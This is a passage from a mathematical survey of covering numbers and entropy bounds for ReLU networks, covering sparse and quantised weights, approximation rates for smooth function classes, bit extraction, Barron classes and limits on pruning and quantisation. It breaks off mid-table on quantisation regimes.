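Ou and Bölcskei prove similar bounds for sparse networks. If at most k weights are nonzero, the factor W²L in the upper bound becomes the smaller of k and W²L. Recording which weights are nonzero adds relatively few bits. Choosing 10,000 positions out of a million takes about 81,000 bits, or eight per nonzero weight, compared with 681 bits for each weight's value.

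The lower bound for sparse networks is slightly weaker, and it holds only when k is at least a constant times d²L. Its logarithm contains the smaller of W and √(k/L) instead of W. With k = 10,000, L = 100 and W = 100, this replaces 100 with 10, so the main term drops from 666 to 346 bits. The true entropy could lie anywhere between these two values, up to the constants.

Suppose instead that every weight is a multiple of 2^(−b) and smaller than 2^(a+1) in magnitude. The entropy is then of order

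W²L · min(a + b, log₂((W+1)^L 2^(aL) / ε)).

At coarse tolerances the logarithm is the smaller term, and the networks are as hard to cover as networks with real-valued weights. At fine tolerances a + b is smaller, and the entropy stops growing because the class is finite and is its own cover.

With a = 1 and b = 7, each weight has 1,023 possible values. For W = L = 100 and ε = 0.01, the logarithm is about 772 and a + b is 8, so the network is well within the flat regime. A network of this size would need several hundred bits per weight to reach the other regime. The lower bound, unlike the upper bound, again has conditions that ordinary networks don't meet. Its proof requires W and L to be at least 960 and L(a + b) to be at least 200,000·log₂ W. With eight bits and width 1,000, the second condition requires about 249,000 layers.

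### Different weights, same function

The rounding argument counts weight settings, not functions. In *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*, Shen (2023) calls two networks functionally equivalent if they agree on every input. Reordering a layer's hidden units gives an equivalent network, whatever the activation, so Shen shrinks the cover by including only settings in which each layer's biases are in descending order. For a layer of m units, these settings make up 1/m! of the total volume.

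The other symmetry of ReLU networks is that multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. This reduces the number of dimensions. One can choose the multiplier so that the largest incoming weight or bias has magnitude exactly B, and the outgoing weights stay within the bound because they do not grow. That largest parameter then needs no rounding, because recording its position and sign is enough.

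Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) combine the two symmetries in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*. For an architecture with S weights and biases and H hidden units, they show that the covering number is at most a constant times ε^(−(S−H)), divided by the number of ways to reorder the units. Plain rounding gives a bound that grows as ε^(−S).

They also prove that S − H is the right exponent for every fixed architecture whose hidden layers each have at least two units. Their lower bound packs a small cube of weight settings in which different settings give different functions once the scaling is fixed. The class therefore has box-counting dimension S − H. The architecture of the hat function has ten weights and three hidden units, so its functions form a seven-dimensional set, described by a crease position and a change of slope for each unit and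 one overall constant.

How much scaling and reordering reduce the bound depends on the shape of the network. With one input and 128 hidden units in a single layer, S is 385 and H is 128, so scaling removes a third of the exponent. At ε = 0.01 this divides the bound by 10^256, and reordering divides it by another 128!, about 3.86 × 10^215. In the network with a million weights, scaling removes 9,900 of 1,000,001 dimensions, or 1%, and reordering removes about 52,000 bits out of hundreds of millions.

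At that size and ε = 0.01, the bound of Deng and colleagues is larger than the one from plain rounding, at about 774 million bits compared with 681 million. Its constant contains an extra factor of 2 for every layer, and the smaller exponent makes up for this only when ε is below about 10^(−2,800). The bound describes the limit of small ε, where its exponent is exact. Ou and Bölcskei's theorem gives the dependence on width and depth at every ε, but its constant is loose.

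Deng and colleagues show that, within a broad family of smooth transformations that act on all weight settings at once, only reordering and rescaling leave the network's function unchanged. Individual settings can still have other equivalents. For example, if a unit outputs zero on every input, changing its outgoing weights has no effect. For networks with one hidden layer, such cases are too rare to matter, and the lower bound is also divided by the number of reorderings. It is not known which deeper architectures behave this way.

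### Removing the weight bound

Without a limit on the weights, the sup-norm covering number is infinite, even if the output is clipped to the range from −1 to 1. Take m thresholds spaced 1/m apart, and for each threshold t, take the ramp 2m(x − t) clipped to that range. Halfway between two neighbouring thresholds, one ramp has reached 1 and the other is still at −1, so the two functions are 2 apart. Since m can be any size, the packing number is infinite at any ε below 2.

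The construction needs steep slopes, and bounding the function's slope makes the entropy finite again even if the weights are unbounded. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves this for networks with one hidden layer on a ball. If the function has Lipschitz constant K and bounded values, one can rewrite the network so that each unit changes the slope by at most 2K. All its parameters then lie in a bounded box, which a finite grid can cover.

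The other way out is to change the distance. In L^1, two clipped ramps with thresholds s and t are at most about 2|s − t| apart, so steepness no longer produces distant functions. Ou and Bölcskei show that for clipped networks with unbounded weights, the L² entropy is at most a constant times

W²L²·log₂(WL)·log₂(1/ε).

This bound holds for any probability distribution on the inputs used to define the average. The proof uses the VC dimension and related quantities rather than a grid of weights, because no finite grid can cover unbounded weights.

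### VC dimension, pseudo-dimension and fat-shattering dimension

The VC dimension applies to functions with two possible values, such as the sign of a network's output. It is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of labels. The pseudo-dimension extends the idea to real-valued functions. It is the largest number of inputs x_i that can be given thresholds y_i so that, for every way of marking the inputs "above" or "below", some function in the class is greater than y_i at each input marked "above" and at most y_i at the others. The fat-shattering dimension at margin γ also requires the function to exceed y_i by at least γ at each input marked "above", so it is never larger than the pseudo-dimension.

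A bound on the VC dimension of networks also gives a bound on their pseudo-dimension with little extra work. The pseudo-dimension of an architecture is at most the VC dimension of an architecture with one additional input and one additional weight, according to *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* (2022). The extra input is the threshold y, and the larger network computes f(x) − y, which is positive when f(x) is above y.

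*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) shows that the largest VC dimension of ReLU networks with S weights and depth L lies between constant multiples of S·L·log(S/L) and S·L·log S. For fully connected networks of width W and depth L, this is about W²L²·log W. The metric entropy with B = 1 and a fixed ε has the same order, although the VC bounds place no limit on the weights. The factor L² therefore appears even when only the sign of the output matters, so the enormous output values in the packing proof are not the only source of the extra factor L.

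Ou and Bölcskei bound the covering number of clipped ReLU networks in four steps. First, clipping to [−1, 1] equals −1 + ρ(x + 1) − ρ(x − 1), where ρ is the ReLU, so a clipped network of depth L is an ordinary network of depth L + 2. Second, the pseudo-dimension of such networks is at most a constant times W²L²·log(WL). Third, their fat-shattering dimension is no larger than their pseudo-dimension. Finally, a theorem of Shahar Mendelson and Roman Vershynin bounds the L² covering number of a class of functions with values between −1 and 1 by 2/ε raised to a constant times its fat-shattering dimension.

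*Orthogonal Statistical Learning* (2019) bounds the entropy more directly from the pseudo-dimension. For functions with values between 0 and M, it compares f(x) with a random level in that range. Two functions that usually fall on the same side of the level are close in L². This reduces the problem to functions with two values, where a 1995 bound by David Haussler applies. The entropy on any set of sample points is then at most twice the pseudo-dimension times log(CM/ε), for a constant C.

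Two simple classes show how far these measures can differ. One contains the 1-Lipschitz functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1]. The other contains the functions x ↦ Kx + c on [0, 1], for all real K and c, with outputs clipped to [−1, 1].

| Measure | Lipschitz functions | Clipped ramps |
|---|---|---|
| Sup-norm covering number | finite | infinite |
| L² covering number | finite | finite |
| Pseudo-dimension | infinite | 2 |
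| Fat-shattering dimension at margin 0.1 | 11 | 2 |

The Lipschitz class has infinite pseudo-dimension because narrow tent functions can place a function's values just above or just below 1/2 at any number of points. With a margin of 0.1, neighbouring points must be at least 0.1 apart, so at most 11 points fit. The ramps have only two free parameters, and clipping them doesn't create new patterns.

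Sup-norm covering numbers suit networks with bounded weights when an error bound must hold at every input. Deng and colleagues point out that such a cover also works in L^p under every input distribution, so it remains valid if the distribution shifts or an adversary perturbs the inputs. The VC dimension suits classifiers, since multiplying a network's output by a positive number changes no labels and large weights are not a problem by themselves. For real-valued networks with unbounded weights and clipped outputs, the pseudo-dimension controls average error. The fat-shattering dimension is preferable when a class has many fluctuations too small to matter at the chosen tolerance.

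When both methods apply, counting weight settings usually gives a tighter bound at small ε than using the pseudo-dimension. In Deng and colleagues' comparison, the pseudo-dimension gives a covering number of order ε^(−C·S·L·log S), while counting weight settings gives ε^(−(S−H)). With S = 1,000,000 and L = 100, the factor L·log₂ S in the first exponent is about 2,000. The pseudo-dimension bound is looser because the pseudo-dimension also counts patterns in which the functions clear their thresholds by far less than ε. For the same reason, a lower bound on the pseudo-dimension gives no lower bound on the covering number as ε shrinks.

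The difference is larger for networks with several outputs, because rounding the weights bounds the error of every output at once, and extra outputs only enlarge the last weight matrix. *Conditional Counterfactual Mean Embeddings* (2026) notes that the common approach treats a network with m outputs as m separate functions, which makes the entropy bound grow in proportion to m. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) also covers the parameters directly for smooth activations such as tanh, because the pseudo-dimension bound for ReLU networks relies on counting the sign patterns of polynomials in the weights, and tanh networks don't produce polynomials.

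## How large a network must be to approximate every smooth function

A network that can approximate every function in a class must be able to compute at least roughly as many distinguishable functions as the class contains. Comparing the entropies of Hölder classes and ReLU networks therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case approximation error, which is the distance from the hardest target in the class to the nearest function the network can compute. For networks with bounded weights, this argument determines how the error depends on width and depth, up to constant factors.

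### The comparison principle

Let F be the set of functions a network can compute and G the set of target functions. If every target lies within ε of some member of F, then the ε-covering number of F is at least the 4ε-covering number of G.

To prove this, take a smallest ε-cover of F, with N members. Every target lies within ε of a network function, which lies within ε of a member of the cover, so every target is within 2ε of a member. These members are network functions, but a cover of G needs centres in G. So for each member that has targets within 2ε of it, we pick one of those targets. Any other target within 2ε of the same member is within 2ε + 2ε = 4ε of the one we picked. We pick at most N targets, and they form a 4ε-cover of G.

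The principle also holds if functions in F approximate a target with errors that get arbitrarily close to ε but never reach it. If the cover is finite, infinitely many of these functions lie in the same ball, so the target is within 2ε of that ball's centre.

Ou and Bölcskei state the principle in this form. Nagler's *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves a version with 3ε, and lets the centres lie outside the set, which makes the picking step unnecessary. *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* (2022) uses packings instead. If two targets are more than 3ε apart, their approximations within ε are more than ε apart, so a packing of targets gives an equally large packing of network functions.

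### Setting the two entropies against each other

Suppose networks of width W, depth L and weight bound B approximate the Hölder class of smoothness s in D dimensions with worst-case error ε. The targets have entropy of order ε^(−D/s) at tolerance 4ε. The networks have entropy of order at most W²L·(L log(WB) + log(1/ε)). By the comparison principle, there is a constant C such that

ε^(−D/s) ≤ C·(W²L² log(WB) + W²L log(1/ε)).

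If B is at most a fixed power of W, then log(WB) is of order log W. When the first term on the right is the larger one, rearranging gives a lower bound on ε directly. When the second is larger, ε^(−D/s) is at most a constant times W²L times its own logarithm. That makes it at most of order W²L log(W²L), which is no more than a constant times W²L² log W. In both cases, for some constant c > 0,

ε ≥ c·(W²L² log W)^(−s/D).

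For Lipschitz functions of ten variables (s = 1, D = 10) and an error of 0.1, W²L² log W must be about 10^10 if we ignore constants. With W = L and natural logarithms, that means a width and depth of about 210, or 9.3 million weights. Halving the error to 0.05 requires W²L² log W to be 1,024 times larger, which raises the width and depth to about 1,100 and the number of weights to 1.3 billion.

In ten dimensions, the factor of 4 in the comparison principle is raised to the tenth power, which divides the target entropy by about a million. Including that factor alone lowers the required width and depth at error 0.1 from 210 to about 8. The argument therefore establishes the growth rate of the required size, but it does not prove that a network of width and depth 100 is too small for this error.

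### Constructions that approach the limit

A lower bound is only informative if some network comes close to it. The usual construction of such a network divides the unit cube into K^D cells of side 1/K and approximates the target on each cell by its Taylor polynomial, with an error of order K^(−s). The network has to find the cell that contains the input, retrieve the polynomial's coefficients and evaluate the polynomial.

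Evaluation is cheap. In 2017 Dmitry Yarotsky showed how to approximate x² by composing the hat function τ with itself. If τ_j is the j-fold composition, a sawtooth with 2^j linear pieces, then

x − τ₁(x)/4 − τ₂(x)/16 − … − τ_r(x)/4^r

is the piecewise linear function that agrees with x² at 2^r + 1 evenly spaced points. Its error is at most 4^(−(r+1)), so five compositions are enough for an error below 0.00025. Multiplication follows from the identity uv = 2((u+v)/2)² − u²/2 − v²/2, and repeated multiplication gives any polynomial.

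Finding the cell also takes little capacity, so the network's size depends mainly on how many coefficients it stores. Using one weight per coefficient gives an error of order S^(−s/D) with S weights. Yarotsky showed in 2018 that very deep networks of fixed width achieve a smaller error for s ≤ 1, and he and Anton Zhevnerchuk extended this to every s in 2020. Zuowei Shen, Haizhao Yang and Shijun Zhang (2022) reached the full rate in width and depth for s ≤ 1. Yunfei Yang (2025) covered every s, but with a rate weaker by a power of log W. The table follows Nagler's survey and omits constants.

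| Construction | Smoothness | Error | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarotsky (2018) | s ≤ 1 | L^(−2s/D) at fixed width | not tracked |
| Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk (2020) | every s | L^(−2s/D) at fixed width | not tracked |
| Shen, Yang and Zhang (2022) | s ≤ 1 | (W²L² log W)^(−s/D) | exponential in L |
| Yang (2025) | every s | (W²L²)^(−s/D) | at least exponential in L |
| Ou and Bölcskei | s = D = 1 | (W²L² log W)^(−1) | 1 |
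| Nagler | every s | (W²L² log W)^(−s/D) | 1 |

The last column matters because larger weights increase the network's entropy. With weights exponential in L, the entropy is of order W²L³ log W instead of W²L² log W. This is more than the comparison principle requires for the error these networks achieve, so the principle no longer shows that the error is the smallest possible.

### Bit extraction

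Bit extraction, which Nagler traces to a 1998 paper by Peter Bartlett, Vitaly Maiorov and Ron Meir, stores a long string of bits in a single weight and uses the network's layers to read them back. The weight θ = b₁/2 + b₂/4 + … stores the bits b₁, b₂, …. The first bit is 1 exactly when θ ≥ 1/2, and 2θ − b₁ holds the remaining bits in the same form. Repeating this step reads the bits one by one.

A ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot jump at 1/2 to read the first bit of θ. If θ stores m bits, it can equal either 1/2 − 2^(−m) or 1/2, and the first bits of these values differ. The network therefore needs a slope of at least 2^m between them, which is why the weights in Shen, Yang and Zhang's construction grow exponentially with depth.

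Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei avoid steep ramps by writing the same bits in base 3, as θ = b₁/3 + b₂/9 + …. The digit 2 never occurs, so θ is at most 1/6 when b₁ = 0 and at least 1/3 when b₁ = 1. The function ρ(6θ − 1) − ρ(6θ − 2), where ρ is the ReLU, rises from 0 to 1 between these values with slope 6, however many bits follow. For example, the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 give θ = 31/81. The function returns the first bit, 1, and is then applied to 3θ − 1 = 4/27, which encodes the remaining bits. It returns 0 at 4/27, 1 at 3 · 4/27 = 4/9, and 1 at 3 · 4/9 − 1 = 1/3.

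A hidden layer of width W can read about log W digits of a number at once, so L layers can read about L log W digits. The network must also produce the right number for each input. Two hidden layers of width W can produce a piecewise linear function with about W² breakpoints, because each unit in the second layer can receive a function that crosses zero in about W places, and the ReLU turns each crossing into a breakpoint. The sum of L such functions has about W²L breakpoints, enough to assign a separate stored number to each of about W²L blocks of cells. The network can therefore retrieve about W²L · L log W = W²L² log W digits in total, which is also the order of its entropy.

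### Storing differences of Taylor coefficients

A coefficient stored on its own to accuracy K^(−s) takes about log K digits. If each coefficient took a bounded number of digits instead, the network could handle K^D ≈ W²L² log W cells, and the error K^(−s) would match the lower bound. For s ≤ 1, Shen, Yang and Zhang kept the number bounded with a version of the zigzag code for Lipschitz functions, in which the network stores only whether each rounded value goes up, goes down or stays the same.

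For s > 1 the required accuracy is finer, and neighbouring values can differ by many times that accuracy. Nagler therefore stores higher-order differences. Let h be s rounded up to a whole number. Along a row of grid points, the h-th differences of a function of smoothness s are at most of order K^(−s), so after rounding they are small integers.

With s = 2 and K = 100, the function x²/2 has the values 0, 0, 2, 4, 8, 12, 18 at x = 0, 0.01, …, 0.06, in units of 0.0001 and rounded down. The first differences are 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, and they grow to about 100 near x = 1. The second differences are 2, 0, 2, 0, 2. For any function whose slope changes at a rate of at most 1, the second differences of the rounded values lie between −2 and 2, so each one fits in a single digit of a suitable base.

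The network recovers the values by summing the differences h times, starting from a few stored initial values. Over a long block, the formula for the repeated sum has large binomial coefficients, which would require large weights. To keep the weights small at any depth, Nagler splits each block into segments of about log W positions and passes the current value and lower-order differences from one segment to the next.

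In several dimensions the network must arrange the grid's rows into one sequence, and the jump from the end of one row to the start of the next would produce large differences. Reordering the grid points doesn't help. The function f(x) = x₁ takes only multiples of 1/K on the grid, so in any order its nonzero second differences are at least 1/K in size. If they were all zero, the sequence would be constant or never repeat a value, but f takes several values, each K^(D−1) times. Nagler instead leaves a gap after each row and fills it with a smooth curve joining the two ends, which roughly doubles the length of the sequence.

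A continuous network also cannot switch abruptly from one polynomial to the next, so its output is unreliable in thin strips along the boundaries between cells. Nagler evaluates the network at 2D + 1 points shifted slightly along the diagonal and takes the median. At most D of these points can fall in the strips, so the median lies between two reliable values. Several earlier constructions took medians one coordinate at a time, which requires 3^D copies of the network. For D = 10 variables, that is 59,049 copies, compared with 21.

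The resulting theorem holds for every s > 0, dimension D, W ≥ 2 and depth L. Networks of width AW and depth AL, with no weight above 1, achieve a worst-case error of at most C·(W²L² log W)^(−s/D). The constants A and C depend only on s and D and grow at most polynomially with D. Together with the lower bound, this determines the rate when the weights grow no faster than a fixed power of the width.

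If the weights are unrestricted, the known upper bound on the VC dimension of ReLU networks gives a lower bound with log(WL) in place of log W. The two bounds agree when the depth is at most a fixed power of the width, or when the width is bounded. Nobody knows whether very large weights help when both width and depth grow but log L is much larger than log W.

### Why the weights must jump

In these constructions, a tiny change in the target can change a weight abruptly. When a value crosses a rounding threshold, a stored digit changes, and a change in the first base-3 digit moves the stored number by 1/3.

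No construction can remove these jumps and keep the fast rates. In 1989, Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved a lower bound on the error when the weights depend continuously on the target. In that case, as *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* recounts, a network with S weights has a worst-case error of at least order S^(−s/D).

A topological argument explains the limit. It places S + 1 bumps of height about S^(−s/D) on separate cubes and takes as targets the sums of these bumps with coefficients between −1 and 1, at least one of which is exactly 1 or −1. The coefficient vectors form the surface of a cube in S + 1 dimensions. By the Borsuk-Ulam theorem, any continuous map from this surface to lists of S real numbers takes the same value at some pair of opposite points. So if the network's S weights depend continuously on the target, some target f and its negative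 −f receive the same weights, and the network computes the same function for both. Since f and −f differ by twice the bump height at some input, the network misses one of them by at least the bump height.

Approximating Lipschitz functions of ten variables to within 0.1 takes about 10^10 weights, ignoring constants, if the weights must depend continuously on the function. The network of width and depth 210 has only 9.3 million weights, but each must store more than 1,000 bits to hold the same information.

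The gain from discontinuous selection depends on depth. At fixed depth, W² log W is about S log S, so the gain is only a logarithmic factor. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk showed that an error of order S^(−γ), with γ between s/D and 2s/D, requires a depth of about S^(γD/s − 1). The largest gain, at γ = 2s/D, requires a depth proportional to the number of weights S, and hence a fixed width.

### Lower bounds for average error

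The lower bound for unrestricted weights in the sup norm uses the VC dimension. If networks approximate every signed sum of bumps to within less than the bump height, their outputs have the right sign at the centre of every bump. The networks can then realise every pattern of labels on these centres, so their VC dimension is at least the number of bumps. This argument fails for L^p errors with finite p, because a network can have the wrong sign at every centre and still have a small L^p error. In 2021 DeVore, Boris Hanin and Guergana Petrova described L^p lower bounds as an open problem.

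*A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* bounds the approximation error from below by combining the targets' packing number with the network's fat-shattering dimension. Clipping the network's outputs to the range of the targets never increases the error, so one can assume that the outputs are bounded. By a theorem of Shahar Mendelson, the log of the clipped networks' L^p packing number at ε is then at most a constant times d·log²(2rd/ε), where d is their fat-shattering dimension at margin ε/32, r is the length of the output range, and the constant depends only on p. If the networks approximate every target to within ε, the packing version of the comparison principle implies that the log of the targets' packing number at 3ε is also at most this bound.

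For ReLU networks with S weights and depth L, the fat-shattering dimension is at most of order S·L·log S. For the Hölder class this gives an error of at least order

(S·L)^(−s/D)·(log S)^(−3s/D)

for every finite p. Since sup-norm constructions also work in L^p, Hölder functions are no easier to approximate on average than at every point, apart from logarithms. For networks with bounded weights, the entropy argument gives the same conclusion without the logarithmic loss, because Hölder classes have the same order of entropy in L^1 as in the sup norm.

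The results are different for monotone functions, meaning here the functions from the D-dimensional unit cube to [0, 1], with D at least 2, that never decrease when any input increases. For networks of threshold units, which output 0 or 1, the sup-norm error over this class is at least 1/2 for every architecture, which the constant function 1/2 already achieves. In L^p, a network of threshold units with two hidden layers can reach an error of order S^(−1/α), where α is the larger of D and (D − 1)p. The error has an extra logarithmic factor when D and (D − 1)p are equal. The lower bound matches this rate up to logarithms.

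The exponent depends on p because a monotone function can jump from 0 to 1 across a surface. Locating the surface to within h takes about h^(−(D−1)) bits. Misplacing it by h gives an error of 1 on a volume of about h, or an L^p error of about h^(1/p). Reaching an L^p error of ε therefore takes about ε^(−(D−1)p) bits. In two dimensions the error falls like S^(−1/2) for p = 1 but only like S^(−1/4) for p = 4. The paper gives no matching construction for ReLU networks, since bit extraction relies on neighbouring values being close, which fails where a monotone function jumps.

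### Trading width for larger or longer weights

The entropy of a network class grows with log B, so the comparison principle does not rule out that larger weights reduce the error. For ReLU networks of fixed depth, however, the architecture alone limits how many times the output can oscillate along a line, so the error stays at or above order (W² log W)^(−s/D) even with unrestricted weights. Sigmoid and tanh networks have a similar limit on oscillation.

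Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude*, designed an activation function without this limit. For s ≤ 1, a fixed depth and L^p error with finite p, they show that the smallest possible error is of order

- (W² log(eWB))^(−s/D) when no weight exceeds B, and
- (W²b)^(−s/D) when each weight has b bits.

The width must be at least 2D + 3, but W and B, or W and b, can otherwise vary independently. The depth depends only on p and s, and 19 hidden layers are always enough for p = 2.

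The lower bound on bits follows from the same counting argument as for a memory with finitely many states, and it holds for any activation. A fixed-depth network has on the order of W² weights, so at b bits per weight it has at most 2^(CW²b) settings for some constant C. The number of settings must be at least the packing number of the targets at 2ε. At the lowest precision, b = 2, every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and a network with the special activation still reaches an error of order W^(−2s/D).

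A network of fixed size can approximate every smooth function to any error ε if its weights are allowed to grow. For functions of D variables with smoothness s, the logarithm of the largest weight B must be of order ε^(−D/s), and a network with six hidden layers and at most 8D + 27 nonzero weights attains this order. For Lipschitz functions of ten variables (D = 10, s = 1) and an error of 0.1, the network has at most 107 nonzero weights, but the largest would have more than four billion decimal digits, ignoring constants. The same decoding method works for a transformer with one attention head.

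The activation, which Li and colleagues call the Dyadic-Triangular Activation, joins a triangular wave to a shifted exponential branch. It is bounded and has Lipschitz constant 1. Because the wave is periodic, scaling up its input produces more oscillations without additional units. A wave of period 1 can also be used to read binary digits, since its value at 2^k·θ depends only on the digits of θ after the k-th, and an exponential can turn the index k into 2^k. Li and colleagues extend the bits law to several other activations, including functions shaped much like the ReLU and the sigmoid.

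### Barron functions and the curse of dimensionality

The exponent s/D shrinks as the number of variables grows, which is called the curse of dimensionality. In 1993 Andrew Barron found a class of functions that seemed to avoid it. If the Fourier transform of a function has a bounded first moment, one hidden layer of W sigmoidal units can approximate the function with an L² error of order W^(−1/2) in any dimension. Such a function is, up to scaling, an average of single units, and if we draw W of those units at random and average them, the mean squared error falls like 1/W.

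Later authors turned this property into a definition. The Barron class for ReLU units consists of all weighted sums of units, and limits of such sums, in which the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1 and each unit's incoming weights and bias form a vector of length 1. *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (Mao and Xu, 2026) compares the entropy of this class with that of classical smoothness classes. The best possible L² error with m bits is of order m^(−1/2 − 3/(2D)) for the Barron class and m^(−1/D) for Lipschitz functions. For ten variables and an error of 0.1, the Barron class takes about 35 bits and the Lipschitz class about 10^10, ignoring constants. Mao and Xu conclude that the rate is dimension-free because the set of target functions is smaller, not because the method is better.

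The Barron class has the same entropy exponent as the class of functions of D variables with (D + 3)/2 square-integrable derivatives. For eleven variables, that is seven derivatives. Polynomials approximate this second class at the same rate as one-hidden-layer networks approximate the Barron class.

The two classes have equal entropy but contain different functions. A single ReLU unit, for example, belongs to the Barron class but has a crease, so it does not have seven derivatives. Barron also proved in 1993 that any method that combines S fixed functions linearly, as polynomial approximation does, has a worst-case L² error of at least order S^(−1/D) on his class. Networks avoid this limit because their units can depend on the target. Entropy implies that no code can beat the m-bit limit, but networks still need far fewer parameters than polynomials do on Barron's class.

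Counting parameters can be misleading in other ways. Mao and Xu give the formula θ₁ cos(θ₂ cos(⌊θ₃x⌋)), where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. It has only three parameters, yet it can approximate every continuous function on [0, 1] to any accuracy. The digits of the parameters contain all the information about the function.

For functions of D variables with r square-integrable derivatives, polynomials with S coefficients have an error of order S^(−r/D), while fixed-width deep ReLU networks with S weights reach S^(−2r/D). But the output of a deep network can be exponentially sensitive to its weights. In the construction Mao and Xu analyse, the weights may also be exponentially large, and their rounding argument uses on the order of S² bits per weight, or S³ in total. With m bits in total, the network's error is therefore of order m^(−2r/(3D)), which is worse than the m^(−r/D) that polynomials achieve up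 to a logarithmic factor.

Mao and Xu note that a better construction might improve this figure, and Nagler's does so for Hölder targets. At fixed width and with weights of at most 1, rounding each weight to about L bits is accurate enough. The network has on the order of L weights, so it takes about m = L² bits in total, and its error of L^(−2s/D) equals the entropy limit, m^(−s/D). For the same number of bits, deep networks therefore gain at most a logarithmic factor over polynomials, and they store the same information in fewer numbers with more bits each.

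It is not known whether deep networks can make a similar trade for Barron-type targets. In *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks*, Ma and Yang (2026) approximate functions whose Fourier transform has a bounded moment of order s. They construct ReLU networks with S nonzero weights, all bounded, and sup-norm error of order S^(−1/2 − s/D) up to logarithms. The depth is only of order (log S)², and an entropy argument shows that this exponent is optimal for networks that shallow. For fixed-width networks with depth proportional to S, their lower bound allows roughly the square of this error, but no known construction reaches it.

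Depth helps much less if one limits a norm of the weights instead of their number. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, extend the Barron construction to many layers. Each layer can be infinitely wide and combines ReLU units applied to functions from the layer below, with coefficients whose absolute values sum to at most 1. For functions of one variable, they prove that any number of layers enlarges the one-hidden-layer class by at most a constant factor. In any dimension, these networks cannot oscillate rapidly along a line. Constructions based on sawtooths and bit extraction exceed the norm limit because they multiply slopes from layer to layer. An L-fold sawtooth has slope 2^L, so its norm grows exponentially with depth.

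## Replacing a network with a smaller or lower-precision one

Engineers often shrink a network before deploying it by pruning it (deleting weights or units), distilling it (training a smaller network to imitate its outputs) or quantising it (storing each weight in fewer bits). Ou and Bölcskei treat all three as the problem of approximating a class of original networks with a class of smaller or lower-precision ones. The comparison principle then applies with the original networks as targets. If every original network lies within ε of some replacement, the replacements' entropy at ε is at least the originals' entropy at 4ε.

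### Fewer weights

Let the originals have width W, depth L and weight bound B, with W and L at least 60, and let the replacements have W′, L′ and B′. Putting the entropy bounds for ReLU networks on both sides gives, for every ε below 1/8,

c·W²L·log₂((W+1)^L B^L / 4ε) ≤ C·W′²L′·log₂((W′+1)^L′ B′^L′ / ε).

If the replacements reproduce every original exactly, this holds for arbitrarily small ε. As ε → 0, the log(1/ε) term dominates both logarithms, and dividing by it leaves c·W²L ≤ C·W′²L′. The smaller class must therefore have at least a constant fraction of the original number of weights, whatever its weight bound.

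Since C/c is about 2.8 billion, this inequality alone rules out no replacement for a network with a million weights. For exact reproduction, the dimension count of Deng and colleagues gives a much sharper bound. A class that contains another cannot have a smaller box-counting dimension, so the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units cannot be smaller in the replacement. For 100 inputs and W = L = 100, that number is 990,101.

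When some error is allowed, larger weights can compensate for a smaller W′²L′. Suppose the depth stays the same and the width falls from 100 to 10. The number of weights falls by a factor of 100, so the logarithm on the right must be about 100 times the one on the left. If B = 1 and we ignore constants, the largest weight must be near 10^199. In general, cutting the number of weights q-fold at the same depth requires weights of order W^q. Even weights that large may not be enough, because a ReLU network of fixed size can oscillate only a limited number of times along a line.

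### Fewer bits per weight

Now keep the architecture and restrict every weight to a set of 2^k values. At most 2^(5W²Lk) networks of this kind exist, so the comparison principle gives 5W²L·k ≥ c·W²L·log₂((W+1)^L B^L / 4ε). The number of weights cancels, which leaves a limit on the bits per weight:

k ≥ (c/5)·log₂((W+1)^L B^L / 4ε).

The worst-case error therefore falls no faster than exponentially in k. For a fixed error and B = 1, the number of bits required grows in proportion to L·log(W+1). The limit holds for any set of 2^k values and any way of choosing among them, so optimising the quantised weights jointly can improve on rounding them one by one by at most a constant factor.

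By the rounding argument for the upper bound on entropy, uniform rounding reaches the same growth rate, but the constants are again far apart. For the network with a million weights at ε = 0.01, rounding takes 681 bits per weight, while the lower limit is far below one bit.

A small network shows how depth affects the error from truncating weights. It has one input, two hidden layers of four units each and three layers of weights, with every weight equal to 0.7 and every bias 0. At x = 1 it outputs 16 × 0.7³ = 5.488. Truncating each weight to four binary places changes 0.7 to 0.6875 and the output to 5.199, an error of 0.289.

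| Depth | Places that guarantee error 0.01 for every such network with weights up to 1 | Places this network needs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 11 |
| 12 | 39 | 27 |

In the general rounding bound, each extra layer can multiply an error by W + 1 = 5, which requires about 2.3 more bits of precision. In this network, each layer multiplies the error by 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, which requires about 1.5 more bits.

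The factor 2.8 is the spectral norm of the 4 × 4 weight matrix. The sensitivity bounds of Gonon and colleagues imply that if such norms can reach r > 1, the rounding step must shrink with depth at least as fast as 1/r^(L−1).

### When extra bits stop helping

Copying a network that has exact weights is a stricter goal than approximating the function the network was meant to learn. In *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks*, Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei (2024) study the approximation of 1-Lipschitz functions on [0, 1] with values between −1 and 1. They use networks whose weights have b binary places and magnitude below 4, and measure the worst-case error in the sup norm.

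Three different things can limit the accuracy:

- **Memory.** The network stores on the order of W²Lb bits, and the targets have entropy of order 1/ε, so the error is at least of order 1/(W²Lb).
- **Arithmetic.** At x = 1, every output is a whole multiple of 2^(−Lb), because each layer adds at most b binary places. The network therefore misses the constant function with value 2^(−Lb)/2 by at least that value. Extra width doesn't help, since adding multiples of 2^(−Lb) gives no finer number.
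- **Architecture.** Even real-valued weights cannot push the error below the limit set by width and depth.

Which limit matters depends on b. Up to constants, the regimes are:

| Regime | Binary places b | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| Under-quantisation | below log(W)/L | falls exponentially in L·b |
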